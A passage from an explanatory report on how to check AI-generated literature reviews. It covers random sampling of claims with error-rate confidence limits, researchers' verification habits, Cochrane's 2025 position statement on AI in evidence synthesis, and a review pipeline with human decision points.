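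2. Check every claim that the decision depends on. For the planner, these might be the degrees of cooling and the cost per tree. Then check statements that something causes something else, claims of consensus, and any important claim with a single source.
3. Number the remaining claims and use a random number generator to pick 30, with each section represented in proportion to its length. Because errors cluster, 30 claims from one section would be a poor guide to the rest.
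4. Find the relevant passage in each source and record a verdict. A checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) has useful categories: supported, partly supported, contradicted, or not enough material to tell. It also requires the checker to preserve conditions, scale and dates. A paper behind a paywall belongs in the last category, as neither a pass nor an error.
5. Ask whether the source made the finding itself or took it from somewhere else.

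The error rate should not include the claims from step 2. The planner picked them because they were important or risky, so they don't represent the review as a whole.

The results for the 30 random claims then mean roughly the following. Each limit holds with 95% confidence.

| Errors in 30 | Best estimate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.2% | 15% |
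| 3 | 10% | 3% | 24% |
| 6 | 20% | 9% | 36% |

If the check finds no errors, the review is good enough as an introduction to the subject, although up to 20 of its 200 claims could still be wrong. If it finds one error, the planner should correct it and check the claims around it. Three errors are a reason to open the source for any claim before using it. With six, the review is better used as a reading list. These cut-offs are judgment calls, and a doctor or an engineer might set them lower.

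Checking fewer claims saves time but misses too much. If 16% of the citations lack support, as Jeong's first judge found, ten random checks will find no unsupported citations about one time in six, and 30 checks will find none less than once in 100 times. But 30 checks are too few to distinguish a good review from an excellent one. If 2% of the claims are wrong, more than half of all random samples of 30 will contain no errors.

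The planner also has to decide in advance whether partial support counts as an error. Suppose one claim contradicts its source and two leave out an important condition. The estimated error rate is 10%, with an upper limit of 24%, if all three count as errors, and 3%, with an upper limit of 15%, if only the contradiction does. It is best to report both rates with their limits.

To find what the review leaves out, the planner needs to run a separate search or check the reference list for a few important papers known from elsewhere. No sample of the review's claims will reveal these omissions.

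### What checking costs researchers

The eight researchers whom Nogueira and colleagues interviewed said they check a model's work at every stage. They first confirm that the papers it suggests are real and relevant, then compare its summaries with the papers. After the model has drafted or polished the text, they check that the meaning hasn't changed. A biologist described copying each title into Google Scholar. Several used one tool to find papers, another to verify them and a third to write. One liked NotebookLM because it links a statement "to the place in the paper" it came from. In the Spanish plume test, however, fewer than half of NotebookLM's exact quotations were on the page it gave.

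The researchers complained that citations sometimes moved to a different phrase when a model rewrote a paragraph, so a reference that was right in the draft could be wrong in the final version. They also complained that spreading their work over several chats left no record of what they had already verified. The reader should therefore take a sample from the final text and keep a list of the verdicts.

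The interviews don't include data on how long this takes. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports times for a smaller job, evaluating and fact-checking a model's answers to background questions. This took 10 to 30 minutes per evidence report in one set of reports and 15 to 60 minutes in another. Most of the models in that study gave no references, so there was less to trace. At ten minutes a claim, the planner's 30 random checks would take five hours, not counting work on the references or the most important claims.

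### What Cochrane and its partners expect

Evidence-synthesis organisations hold authors responsible for this work. In November 2025 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, issued joint rules with the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes authors ultimately responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI and compliance with legal and ethical standards. Authors must demonstrate that using AI will not compromise the review, according to the New York Medical College library's summary in *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*.

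Flemyng and colleagues say that people should oversee any use of AI, and that authors should report fully any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". That would include a model that screens papers or rates the quality of studies, and certainly one that writes conclusions. They also ask developers to follow the RAISE recommendations on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis, and to publish enough information for authors to decide whether a tool is suitable.

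Developers have begun to design for these rules. In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) describe a ten-stage system for systematic reviews that stops for a human decision at five points, including the scope of the review, disagreements in screening and the final interpretation. The system copies statistical results directly from the analysis files, so the language model can't alter them as it writes, and it scans the text for 12 patterns of exaggerated claims. They calculate that if each stage were 95% accurate and errors were independent, only 60% of results would pass through all ten stages without error. They consider this too pessimistic, partly because people correct errors along the way.

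Lin and Yeh had not yet tested the system's accuracy or how well the scan for exaggeration works. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown whether their human decision points make the results more accurate. A person who approves a summary without opening the paper meets an oversight rule but hasn't checked that the paper supports the summary. Authors who have to show that AI hasn't compromised their review would have more convincing evidence if they checked a random sample of claims and reported how many they checked, how many failed and what they counted as a failure.
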